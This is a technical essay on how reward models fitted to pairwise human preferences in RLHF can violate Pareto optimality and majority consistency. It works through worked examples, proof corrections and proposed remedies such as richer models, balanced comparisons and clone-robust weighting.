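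The published proof gives the majority voters the parameter vector (1, 1). That vector assigns c' a reward of −ε + δε, which is negative because δ is less than one. These voters would therefore rank c above c', and the preference would not be unanimous. A footnote in the paper lists the reward with the opposite sign. Nasipuri and colleagues also say that the proof contains an incorrect parameter vector and can be corrected.

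Replacing the majority's vector (1, 1) with (1, 2/δ) repairs the proof. The reward of c' becomes −ε + 2ε = ε, above c's reward of zero, and the other candidates keep their places in the ranking as long as ε is less than one. In the four-candidate example, δ is one half, which is why the majority voters have the vector (1, 4). The loss depends only on the rankings, so the rest of the proof doesn't use the majority's vector and the theorem still holds.

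*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses a different repair, keeping the vector (1, 1) and setting δ = 2 so that c' gains more on the second feature than it loses on the first. This works for cross-entropy because θ₂ is zero at the core optimum, and any δ works once ε is small enough. For a loss whose optimum might have a positive θ₂, δ may have to be small, and in that case the only repair is to change the voters' vector.

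The survey also simulated its version, with ε = 0.01 and 60% of voters in the majority. The simulated voters answered with some random noise, so the model was fitted to estimates of the true shares. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, BTL fitting broke both axioms in all thirty runs. More data made the violations more frequent, as expected when the error lies in the optimum itself. A rule built to satisfy both axioms broke neither at that sample size, but both methods ranked *a* first. The failure in this construction affects the bottom of the ranking, so it would have little effect on a policy trained to produce the best response.

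### How large is the error?

In the four-candidate example, the fitted reward for c' is only 0.0024 below that for c. This gives c' a predicted win rate of 49.94%, although it actually wins every vote. At β = 5, a fully optimised policy would multiply the odds of c against c' by only 1.012.

The error also disappears if c' is far enough from c. Moving c' to (−0.1, 0.05), ten times as far from c in the same direction, leaves the voters' rankings unchanged but gives the unanimous pair more influence on θ. The optimum moves to about (0.165, 0.479). Because the second entry is now more than twice the first, c' scores 0.0074 above c. Along this line, the violation ends near (−0.079, 0.039), where c' is about a sixteenth as far from c as b is. The violation is largest roughly halfway to that point, where c' scores only about 0.0055 below c.

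With four candidates arranged like this, c' must be a near-duplicate of c, so few users would see the mistake. Not every violation is small, however. The unanimous pair is one of six pairs in this example, and in a larger pool it could be one of thousands.

Suppose the pool contains a hundred very close variants of each of a, b and c, and a single c' at (−1, 1), which is as far from c as b is. The same three voters all still rank c' above every variant of c. Two of them rank it below every variant of b, and the minority voter ranks it above everything. There are 30,000 comparisons between the three groups and only 300 that involve c'. The optimum is about (0.416, 0.090), close to that of the core alone, and c' receives a reward about 0.33 below c's. The model therefore gives c' a 42% chance of beating c, even though every voter prefers c'. At β = 5, the policy's odds of producing c rather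 than c' go up by a factor of about five.

Near-duplicates also contribute here, but in a different way, by adding to the number of disputed comparisons. The response that the fit misplaces has no close neighbour. The same imbalance could arise without near-duplicates if many responses were similar in the features on which voters disagree.

### Disagreement as a budget

Hollender and Kraiczy offer an explanation of why PO fails that also accounts for these sizes. PO holds when all voters have the same feasible ranking. In that case, multiplying one voter's parameter vector by an ever larger number widens every reward gap in the right direction. The loss approaches its lowest possible value on all pairs at once, so there is no trade-off between pairs.

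When some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss contains a penalty for each side. Widening the gap between the rewards of a and b lowers one penalty and raises the other, and beyond a certain point the total only grows. If the disputed pairs together cover all directions in the feature space, θ cannot keep growing in any direction without eventually raising the loss. The data therefore limit the length of θ, even though the developers have set no limit. The same holds for any loss that has a lower bound and grows without limit as the model's disagreement with a voter increases.

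Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite budget. The fit divides a limited amount of θ among directions, favoring those that lower the loss most. A comparison between two very different responses has a long difference vector, so a small change in θ changes its reward gap a lot. A direction that recurs in many comparisons affects many terms of the loss. A rare comparison with a short difference vector gets what remains of the budget, even if every voter agrees on it.

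In the four-candidate example, the reward gap between c' and c would have to be 2.2 for the model to predict that c' beats c 90% of the time. Because c' and c are so close together, such a gap requires the reward of a or of b to differ from c's by at least 63. Voters disagree about both of those comparisons, and at a gap of 63 the voters on the losing side would add at least 21 to the average loss. The better prediction for c' against c would reduce the loss by only about 0.6. PO requires only the correct order, not a 90% prediction, but the first small steps toward that prediction reduce the loss very little.

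Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with a single voter to separate the effect of the limit from the effect of disagreement. The three candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), and the voter's vector is (ε, 1), with ε between zero and one. If δ is small enough, the voter ranks a over c over b. Hollender and Kraiczy then require θ to have length one.

Two of the three comparisons, a against b and a against c, lie almost exactly along the first feature, while c against b has a difference vector that shrinks with δ. As δ approaches zero, the loss approaches

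2 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln 2,

and among vectors of length one this is smallest at (1, 0). For small δ the optimum stays close to that point. Its first entry exceeds its second, so the reward of c, which is δ(θ₂ − θ₁), is negative. The model ranks b above c and contradicts the only voter there is.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the voter values a, c and b at 0.5, 0.05 and 0. Among vectors of length one, the one with the lowest loss, 1.34, is about (0.998, 0.055). It gives c a reward of −0.094, which is below b's reward of 0. The voter's own vector, shortened to length one, ranks all three candidates correctly but has a loss of 1.68. Its loss is higher because the loss depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, and the voter's vector separates a from the others by less than half as much.

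Without the length limit, the conflict disappears, because a long enough vector in the voter's own direction brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But developers may limit the length themselves, for example by penalizing large parameters to keep training stable. In this example, a penalty of about a quarter of θ's squared length has exactly the same effect as the length limit. A penalty on the squared rewards preserves PO when rewards are free, because it leaves the Borda order unchanged. But when the reward model is linear, a penalty on the parameters can break PO even if all voters agree.

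The budget explanation suggests two possible remedies. One is a reward model flexible enough that pairs no longer compete for the same parameters, and the other is a pool of comparisons in which no direction dominates. Hollender and Kraiczy examine both and find that the flexible models they study, polynomials and small neural networks, have their own failures.

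## Does it help to have every voter's complete ranking?

BTL fitting can break the axioms even when every voter ranks every candidate, as the five-voter profile and the four-response example show. Ge and colleagues say that assuming complete rankings makes their negative results stronger, because it rules out other explanations. Ordinary comparison data can mislead a reward model because annotators answer carelessly, or because developers leave pairs out or compare some pairs more often than others, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' counterexample. With complete rankings, each voter compares every pair exactly once and never contradicts an earlier answer. Poor generalisation can't be the cause either, since the axioms concern the same candidates that the voters ranked.

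A fit to fewer comparisons can avoid this failure. If developers asked the five voters only about a and b, the fit would put a above b, as three of them want. But if developers pick a voter and a pair at random for each comparison, with all voters and all pairs equally likely, the fitted rewards approach those for the complete rankings as the number of comparisons grows, and the fit again fails to put a above b.

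### The loss depends only on the tally

The BTL loss adds up one term per vote, so the only information it uses about the voters is the number of votes on each side of each pair. Two different profiles with the same tally therefore get the same fit, whether the rewards are free or linear.

The smallest example has two voters. In one profile, the first voter ranks a over b over c and the second ranks c over b over a. In another, the first voter ranks b over a over c and the second ranks c over a over b. The voters split one to one on every pair in both profiles, so the loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal. Yet both voters put b in the middle in the first profile and a in the middle in the other.

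Now add a third voter, who ranks a over b over c, to each profile. In both profiles, voters then prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c by two to one, so BTL fitting gives the same rewards. But two of the three voters rank a first in the first profile, while each candidate has one first place in the second. We therefore can't tell from the pairwise tally whether a majority ranks a first.

Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency don't require complete rankings. Both can be checked from the features, which determine which rankings are feasible, and the share of voters who prefer one candidate to the other in each pair. A share of 100% is a unanimous preference, and a share above 50% is a majority. A rule that uses only these shares can satisfy even majority consistency. A candidate that a majority ranks first wins all its pairs, so the rule only needs to put a candidate that wins all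 its pairs first whenever some feasible ranking allows it.

In the four-response example, the tally shows that all voters prefer c' to c, and the majority preferences together give the ranking a, b, c', c. To find parameters that respect any such list of pairwise preferences, Ge and colleagues require each preferred candidate's reward to exceed the other's by at least 1. They then use linear programming to find a θ that satisfies all these inequalities or prove that none exists. BTL fitting uses the same tally but still gets the order of c' and c wrong, even though the tally contains enough information to order them correctly.

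### Estimating unanimity and majorities

In practice, each annotator labels a tiny fraction of the pairs, so developers have to estimate the tally. Unanimity is the hardest part of it to establish. If a share p of a large population dissents on some pair, the chance that k randomly chosen voters include no dissenter is (1 − p)^k. When all k agree, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/k for large k.

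| Voters asked, all agreeing | Dissent still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

It takes at least five unanimous answers to rule out a majority on the other side. Proving that everybody agrees requires asking the whole population, which developers can do if they care only about a fixed panel of annotators.

It takes fewer answers to identify which option the majority prefers when the majority is large. If 60% of the population prefers a to b, about 65 answers give a 95% chance that the sample shows a majority for a. If only 51% prefers a, it takes about 6,800.

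Positive results need only the unanimous preferences and the direction of each majority. LCPO, the rule that Ge and colleagues built to satisfy both axioms, uses nothing else, and they suggest estimating these relations by sampling. However, their guarantee applies to the true relations. Unanimous preferences never conflict, since any one voter's ranking satisfies PO. A developer who treats nearly unanimous preferences the same way can end up with contradictory requirements. For example, 34 voters might rank 34 candidates arranged in a circle, all going in the same direction but each starting from a different candidate. For each candidate, 33 of the 34 voters (97%) prefer it to the next one in the circle, so no ranking can respect all of these preferences. Sampling is not enough to prevent this mistake, because a hundred answers that all agree cannot rule out 3% dissent.

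In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) build the uncertainty into the axioms, restating several of them for preference models, including Condorcet consistency. In an ordinary election, this axiom requires that a candidate who beats every other candidate by a majority comes first. Their version adds a tolerance ε, and setting ε to zero gives the exact axiom. They doubt that majority consistency carries over, since a reward model has no single winner to choose.

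### Filling in a voter's ranking from a few answers

Developers could instead ask each voter several questions, fit a separate parameter vector to that voter's answers, and use it to predict the rest of the voter's ranking. They would then apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Ge and colleagues cite earlier systems that worked this way, including WeBuildAI, a 2019 framework for participatory decisions.

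Learning a voter's complete ranking takes fewer questions if rewards are linear. In general, a developer needs at least 22 yes-or-no questions to identify one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten candidates. If rewards are linear in two features, at most 90 of those rankings are feasible, and seven well-chosen questions are enough. This assumes that the voter answers without error and has linear preferences.

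Badly chosen questions can cause predicted rankings to miss a unanimous preference. This can happen with the four earlier responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c' = (−0.01, 0.005), if we ask each of the three voters only about a, b and c. A common way to fit a voter's vector is to take the shortest one that gives the preferred response in each answered pair a reward at least 1 higher than the other. This gives (1, 0) for the two majority voters, whose true vector is (1, 4), and (−1, 0) for the minority voter. The vector (1, 0) assigns c' a reward of −0.01 and c a reward of 0, so it predicts that the two majority voters prefer c to c', although all three voters prefer c'.

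The predicted majority ranking is now a, b, c, c', which is feasible. A rule that satisfies PMC on the predicted rankings must output this ranking, which contradicts the real voters' unanimous preference for c' over c. Asking each voter to compare c and c' directly would have prevented the error.

### One label per pair

A theorem in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the failures. It states that RLHF satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency under an assumption that the paper calls mild and realistic. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarises the assumption as a single evaluator for each comparison, but the assumption is stricter, because every pair of distinct responses must be labelled, each by exactly one person. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may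 form a cycle, even when they all come from one person.

The reward class also matters. In the proof, each of the n responses to a prompt has its own free reward, so the fitted order follows the Borda count, as before. With one label per pair, each observed share is either 0 or 1, and the Borda count is the number of comparisons a response won. If the labels agree with some ranking, the top response has n − 1 wins, the next n − 2, and so on down to zero, so the fit reproduces the ranking. A response that won all its comparisons comes first, because it has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2.

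(In exactly these cases no finite rewards minimise the loss. The published proof sets the derivative to zero and skips over this, but the theorem survives under the convention that Ge and colleagues use for such cases.)

The theorem and the failures are compatible because Xiao and colleagues count majorities over the labels. When a pair has one label, that label is the majority, whatever the rest of the population thinks. Take a large population with the preferences of the five-voter profile, where 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and everyone prefers b to c. Let one randomly chosen person label each pair. The labels then give:

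- the population's majority ranking, a over b over c, with a chance of 36%;
- a ranking with b first, with a chance of 40%;
- a cycle, with a chance of 24%.

BTL fitting satisfies PMC with respect to the labels in all of these cases, but it reliably recovers the population's majority ranking only in the first. Extra labels on each pair make recovery less likely if each label enters the pool separately. The chance that the fit puts a strictly above b falls from 36% with one label per pair to 30% with three and about 3% with a hundred. Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency of current practice as largely an incidental result of the cost of labelling, and propose replacing multiple labels on a pair with the majority's choice.

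With a linear reward model, one label per pair does not guarantee that the fit respects unanimous preferences either. In the four-response example, suppose the minority voter labels the pair (b, c') and majority voters label (b, c) and the pairs that involve a. All three voters prefer c' to c, so the label for that pair favours c' whoever gives it. The labels then agree with the ranking a, c', b, c. A model with a free reward for each response would reproduce this ranking, but no linear reward on these features can. The linear fit is about (5.2, −5.2) and puts c' last, about 0.08 below c. This violates PO, while PMC does not apply because the labelled ranking isn't feasible.

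How well the assumption matches practice depends on how the labels are collected. Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT, whose annotators saw four to nine responses per prompt. But if one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, free rewards for that prompt reproduce that annotator's ranking, and there is no disagreement to aggregate. The same is true when a prompt has two responses and one label. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, which brings different people's preferences into conflict. The free-reward theorem leaves this out.

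If different people label the pairs, cycles become common and PMC rarely applies. If the population is evenly divided on every pair, each label is a coin flip. With four responses, the labels then form a consistent ranking 37.5% of the time, and with nine, about once in 190,000. Some response wins all its comparisons 50% of the time with four responses and 3.5% of the time with nine. Real populations are less evenly divided, so these figures are the worst case.

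Xiao and colleagues also report that Pareto optimality and majority consistency fail under their assumption, but this reveals little about BTL fitting. They apply Pareto optimality to the labels, so each label counts as a unanimous preference. If the labels form a cycle, no method can produce a ranking that respects them all. The paper's appendix describes both axioms as not well defined in this setting.

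### What pairwise answers conceal

Some questions about voters can't be answered from the tally alone. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask whether a developer can work out what kinds of annotators are in a population, and in what proportions, when nobody records who they are. In their model, each person has a linear reward function with its own parameter vector and chooses between responses with BTL probabilities. Infinitely many people each answer one question.

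Having every voter's complete ranking does not help if the question is a choice between two responses. Suppose half the population has some preference vector and the other half has its opposite. For any pair, let x be the difference between the scores that the first half gives the two responses. The first half picks the first response with probability σ(x) and the other half picks it with probability σ(−x), which average to 50% whatever the size of x. A strongly divided population therefore produces the same data as an indifferent one, and collecting more data of this kind would not distinguish them.

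Asking each person to pick the best of three responses removes the obstacle. Chidambaram and colleagues take this from a 2012 econometrics result by Fox and colleagues, who showed that such choices determine the distribution of vectors under mild conditions, provided the responses vary enough.

A one-feature example shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose three responses have feature values 1, 0 and −1. In a divided population, half the people have the parameter 2 and half have −2. In an indifferent population, everyone has 0. Both populations split evenly on every pair. But when people pick one of the three, 12% of the divided population chooses the middle response, compared with 33% of the indifferent one. The two-voter profiles at the start of this section differ in the same way. The voters' favourites among the three are a and c in the first profile, and b and c in the second.

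An even split can also hide ties, because annotators who see no difference between two responses must still choose one if the form offers no other option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data are enough to distinguish lasting differences between people from ties hidden by a forced choice.

None of this explains why BTL fitting breaks PO and PMC, since both axioms depend only on the tally. The missing information matters for anyone who wants to train separate models for different groups or use a voting rule that counts first places. Developers who prefer to keep two-way comparisons can recover part of it by recording which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator in a broad class can use anonymous comparisons to consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between annotators,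 but that pairs of answers from the same person are enough. If two comparisons involve different responses whose features differ by 1 in the same direction, the same person's two answers would point the same way 79% of the time in the divided population above, compared with 50% in the indifferent population.

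## Can a richer reward model or better-chosen comparisons prevent the failures?

Neither a richer reward model nor better-chosen comparisons can prevent the failures in general. A more flexible model can fix a violation that a simpler one produces. But with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width, the fitted reward still contradicts a unanimous preference on some other responses. Balanced comparisons restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards under conditions that real data do not meet, and even then pairwise majority consistency can fail. Both remedies remain attractive because developers could keep minimising a loss over pairs and change only the model or the data.

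### Polynomial rewards

A polynomial reward of degree k can multiply up to k features together, so the linear model is the case k = 1. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every k there are candidates and voters for which loss-based fitting violates both Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Their proof uses only two features and three voters, and it covers all losses that are strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, including cross-entropy.

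Two of the three voters care only about getting more x, and the third cares only about getting more y. One candidate is at the origin and another is at (δ, δ), where δ is a tiny positive number, so all three voters prefer the second. For a polynomial reward of degree k, there are k(k + 1) further candidates, which makes four in total for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten.

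To place the further candidates, Hollender and Kraiczy first treat the origin and its near-copy as a single point and work out the best free rewards. These start at 0 for the origin and rise in the majority's order. Hollender and Kraiczy then place the candidates where the formula −x − y gives these rewards. The positions lie on k parallel lines, with k + 1 candidates on each. From one candidate to the next, y falls faster than x rises, so the formula ranks these candidates by x, as the majority does. For k = 1 and cross-entropy, the two further candidates are at about (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75), with rewards of 0.52 and 0.88.

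No polynomial can have a lower loss than −x − y, which already matches the best free rewards. The layout also rules out a second optimum. Suppose another polynomial of degree at most k gave the same rewards. Its difference from −x − y is zero at k + 1 points on each line, which is more roots than a non-zero polynomial of degree k can have there. The difference is therefore zero along every line, so it has each line's equation as a factor. The product of the k equations already has degree k, so the difference must be a constant multiple of that product. The difference is also zero at the origin, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are identical.

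At (δ, δ) the formula gives −2δ, below the origin's reward of 0. As in the linear proof, a small enough δ barely moves the optimum, so the fitted polynomial ranks the origin above the near-copy, although all three voters prefer the near-copy. It also violates PMC, because the majority ranks by x, which is a feasible ranking. Near the origin, the fitted reward falls when either feature rises, even though no voter wants less of either.

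### Neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality (PO) can fail when the reward model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, for every fixed width h of at least 2, given a suitable finite limit on the size of the parameters. Such a network adds up the outputs of h units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a weight. The reward is therefore piecewise linear, with one crease per unit. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but the theorem applies to networks with a fixed width and limited parameters.

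The proof follows the same plan but needs more candidates, because a network can bend in many places. The target reward depends only on x + y and falls across h parallel strips, more steeply in each strip than in the one before. A network of width h has at most h creases, which cut the plane into at most q = 1 + h + h(h − 1)/2 pieces. Hollender and Kraiczy put 3q candidates in each strip, with no three on a line. Some piece must then contain at least three candidates from the same strip, and these three determine the network's linear function on that piece.

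Any optimal network must therefore have the target's slope somewhere in every strip. For almost any choice of how quickly the slope steepens from strip to strip, h units can produce h such slopes only if all the creases are parallel. The network must then equal the target around the critical pair, so it gives the near-copy with slightly more of both features a lower reward than the original, although every voter prefers the near-copy. The construction uses 27 candidates for a network of width two and 1,683 for width ten.

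The theorem covers only PO, but PMC also fails on the same instance. The majority ranks the candidates by x, and a network with a single active unit, max(0, x), reproduces that ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failures extend to deeper networks and to transformers of any fixed architecture. Nobody has proved this, so the theorems do not yet cover the reward models that developers train.

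### What extra capacity can repair

Both theorems show that a given model fails on some set of candidates, not that one set makes every model fail. For any n distinct candidates and any rewards, some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 gives those candidates exactly those rewards. A degree-seven polynomial can therefore match any rewards on the eight candidates that make quadratics fail. If the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the degree-seven fit reproduces the free rewards and satisfies PO on these candidates, but PMC can still fail, as it does with free rewards.

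A linear model with 4,000 features can do the same for up to 4,001 candidates in general position. Nasipuri and colleagues name richer features as one way to make a desired ranking feasible, but they choose a different remedy.

Matching the free rewards on the training responses does not settle what happens to other responses. The four earlier responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c' = (−0.01, 0.005), show the difficulty. The linear fit ranks c' too low, but a quadratic can give all four their free rewards, which are 1.51 for a, 1.14 for b and c', and 0 for c. One that does so is

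−84.9x + 57.6y + 28.4x².

The coefficients are large because the reward has to change by 1.14 between two responses that are only 0.011 apart. Suppose a new response is at (1.9, 1.03), close to a. The two majority voters, with the vector (1, 4), value it at 6.02 and a at 6. The minority voter, with the vector (−1, 0), values it at −1.9 and a at −2. All three prefer the new response, but the quadratic scores it 0.64, well below a.

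Other quadratics pass through the same four points, but each also contradicts these voters' unanimous preferences somewhere, because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate along any line through the feature space. A large network may likewise fit every training response and still give no PO guarantee for the new text it scores while the policy trains.

### Richer features and conflicting preferences

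Dong and colleagues study what happens when the features themselves become more detailed. Their reward model first maps each response to an embedding, a list of features, and then applies a function that may be as complicated as needed. The only restriction is that two responses with the same embedding must have the same reward. They measure the *excess loss*, which is the cross-entropy loss minus the lowest loss that any predictions could achieve, and prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

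- the *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same;
- the *agreement cost*, which comes from predicting the remaining preferences with a single reward per embedding.

In their smallest example, two thirds of the choices favour response 1 over 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. A coarse embedding gives responses 1 and 3 the same features, so the model must predict a 50% split between them where the true share is 67%. A finer embedding separates all three responses, but no rewards can reproduce the cycle. The three reward gaps around it must sum to zero, but matching the true shares would require them to sum to 3 ln 2, about 2.08.

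The average loss, which the example leaves implicit, is the same under either embedding. In both cases the best fit makes all three rewards equal, which gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison, against a minimum of 0.637 for perfect predictions. The excess of 0.057 is all embedding loss under the coarse embedding and all agreement cost under the fine one.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data and on three real datasets:

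- Jester, in which people rate jokes;
- Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi;
- MT-Bench, in which people judge answers in multi-turn conversations with chatbots.

They varied the number of dimensions in embeddings from pretrained sentence encoders. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They conclude that the best number of dimensions depends on the dataset.

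The split alone cannot explain a total that rises again. If a larger embedding keeps every coordinate of a smaller one, it still allows every reward function the smaller one allowed, so the lowest achievable loss on the same preferences cannot go up. The total may rise because gradient descent stopped before the optimum. In the DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of responses, so they refitted nothing at each dimension.

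They also examine rounds of joint training in which responses with high rewards become more common. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all responses in the data have the same reward. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data.

A higher agreement cost is not a violation of PO or PMC. In the three-response example, the voters are not unanimous on any pair and the majorities form a cycle, so neither axiom applies. But a coarse embedding breaks PO if it merges two responses of which every voter prefers the same one. The trade-off is therefore no reason to keep an embedding coarse if the goal is to satisfy these axioms.

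### Balanced comparisons

The second remedy keeps the linear reward model and changes the comparisons. Which of two responses a linear voter prefers depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors. The length of that difference affects only how strongly the pair influences the fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy use this to extend Pareto optimality beyond the responses in the data. If every voter prefers a move in some direction, the fitted θ must give that move a positive reward, even if no comparison points that way. When the voters agree on at least one direction, θ meets this requirement exactly when it is a non-zero weighted sum of the voters' vectors with no negative weights.

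They prove that loss-based fitting satisfies this stronger form of PO in an idealised setting:

- the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, and every voter answers all of them;
- all difference vectors have the same length;
- the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below, differentiable and rising at zero;
- at least two voters have vectors that point in different directions.

Lengths may also vary at random, provided they are bounded and their distribution is the same for every direction and every voter.

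The proof relies on symmetry. When directions are uniform, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's vector, with smaller angles giving lower losses. Suppose θ gives a negative reward to a move that every voter wants. Adding enough of that move to θ, while keeping its length the same, can reduce its angle to every voter's vector. Every voter's loss then falls, so the original θ was not optimal. The last condition on the list ensures that an optimum exists, because if all the voters' vectors pointed the same way, θ could grow without limit.

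With cross-entropy, symmetry also determines the exact direction of θ. Each comparison pulls θ along its difference vector, in proportion to the gap between the observed and predicted shares. These pulls cancel at the optimum, so the difference vectors have the same sum whether they are weighted by observed or predicted shares. Over all directions, the predicted sum points along θ, while each voter contributes to the observed sum a vector that points along that voter's own vector and has the same length for every voter. θ therefore points along the sum of the voters' vectors after each is scaled to length one. This sum gives every voter's vector a positive weight, so PO follows.

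The same formula shows why PMC fails. Suppose 51% of voters have the vector (1, 0) and 49% have (0, 1). The majority favours more of the first feature, so PMC over all directions requires θ to point along (1, 0). The BTL fit points along (0.51, 0.49), so it penalises a change that adds 1 to the first feature and takes 1.2 from the second, although 51% of voters want that change. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PMC fails in the idealised setting for every strictly convex loss that meets their other conditions. They also question whether PMC is desirable here, because it would make the result jump from one group's direction to the other's when the majority switched.

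In an earlier abstract, for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hollender and Kraiczy made the broader claim that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" exactly in the limit. In the revised paper, they limit the positive result to PO, add the condition on lengths and prove that PMC can fail. Dong and colleagues repeat the broader claim, citing the work as showing that reweighting the loss can enforce both axioms.

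### Unequal lengths and the choice of units

Uniformly distributed comparison directions don't guarantee Pareto optimality if some comparisons are longer than others. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with two groups of voters, nearly equal in size, whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions along the diagonal. (They used GPT-6 to complete the proof, which they then verified.) If differences along the second feature are twice as long as those along the first, the fitted vector tilts by about seven degrees, enough to reverse the few directions on which the two groups agree. These directions are rare because the groups disagree about almost everything, so the example doesn't suggest that failures are frequent.

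Developers who use fixed features can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This leaves each linear voter's answers unchanged but gives comparisons with short difference vectors more influence. The table shows the effect on the four responses, whose majority ranking is a, b, c', c.

| Comparisons used for the fit | Direction of θ | Fitted ranking |
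|---|---|---|
| The six original pairs | (0.34, 0.20) | a, b, c, c' |
| The six pairs, scaled to length one | (−0.40, 2.03) | b, a, c', c |
| All directions equally, length one | (−0.52, 1.94) | b, a, c', c |
| The same, after multiplying the second feature by 4 | (0.41, 5.66) | a, b, c', c |

Scaling the six pairs corrects the unanimous pair but puts b first, which violates majority consistency. The new error may be worse for training a policy because it affects the top of the ranking, while the old one affected only two near-identical responses at the bottom. At β = 5, a gap of 0.40 multiplies the odds of b against a by about seven.

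The last row uses the same voters and responses in different units. A linear reward model can produce the same rankings whether a feature is measured in metres or in centimetres, because adjusting θ can offset the change. But directions that are uniform in one set of units are not uniform in another. Both idealised fits satisfy PO, but which response comes first depends on a choice of scale unrelated to the voters. Here, multiplying the second feature by four happens to recover the majority's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has any natural standard for balancing the data.

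### Near-duplicates and reweighting

Near-copies of one response can change which response comes first, as the paraphrases of c did in the five-voter profile. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards arbitrarily little. They assume that every voter gives similar values to similar responses and that the data show the true share of voters who prefer each response in a pair. Under these assumptions, BTL fitting with a penalty on the squared rewards is not robust to approximate clones.

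Their alternative gives each response a weight and multiplies the loss on each pair by the weights of both responses. A response's weight is the share of the space of all possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. In a unit square with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. The other two fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

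Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. It ranks responses by a weighted win rate, in which each win counts in proportion to the weight of the losing response. With unconstrained rewards and positive weights, Pareto optimality still holds, for the same reason as with the Borda count.

Weighting does not guarantee PMC. In the five-voter profile, the weighted fit ranks a first, as PMC requires, only if c has less than a fifth of the total weight. Adding paraphrases of c no longer changes the result, but the result still depends on how much of the space lies around c, and therefore on how developers define the space.

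In a small case study, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini respond to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. They then trained neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The study shows that near-copies can change a result, but it used simulated annotators and a single prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues say it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

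Reweighting can also restore PO for a linear reward model in some cases. In the earlier example with a hundred variants each of a, b and c and a single c', the ordinary fit put c' about 0.33 below c, although every voter preferred c' to c. Scaling every difference to length one barely helps, because the disputed comparisons are still a hundred times as numerous, and c' stays about 0.30 below c. Giving each group of variants the same total weight as c' moves θ to about (0.10, 1.19). This puts c' about 1.1 above c, and the fit reproduces the majority's ranking.

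With the original four responses, clone weights make the error worse and scaling the lengths corrects it, the reverse of what happened with the hundred variants. Because c' is a near-copy of c, clone weights count the two as one response and reduce the influence of the only comparison that separates them. If a, b and the pair c and c' each have a third of the weight, c' ends up about 0.0046 below c, nearly twice as far as before.

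### Applying the data remedies in practice

Scaling lengths is the easiest of these changes. It suits reward models built on text embeddings, an approach that *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) describes as efficient and scalable. When developers also train the underlying language model, the features change during training and the theorem no longer applies directly. Uniform directions are much harder to obtain. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Developers could then give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collect more if there are too few.

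However, developers cannot freely choose the direction of a comparison, because they can only compare texts that a model or a person has written, usually in answer to the same prompt. The number of directions needed to cover the space also grows very quickly with the number of features. With only 100 features, it takes at least three million directions to ensure that every possible direction is within 60 degrees of one of them. Because a fit averages over the data, it might come close to the ideal with far fewer, but Hollender and Kraiczy leave the required sample size as an open question.

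Even a large random sample would not guarantee exact PO when there are few voters and many features. With three principles as voters and 4,000 features, the sums of the voters' vectors fill only a three-dimensional part of the space. A θ fitted to a finite random sample will almost always be slightly outside that part, and will then reverse some direction on which all three principles agree. More data should make these violations smaller, but PO over all directions would still fail unless small errors were tolerated.

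The theory behind clone weights assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but developers often generate new responses for each comparison and never reuse them. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one candidate, but they leave the effect of the grouping method to future work.

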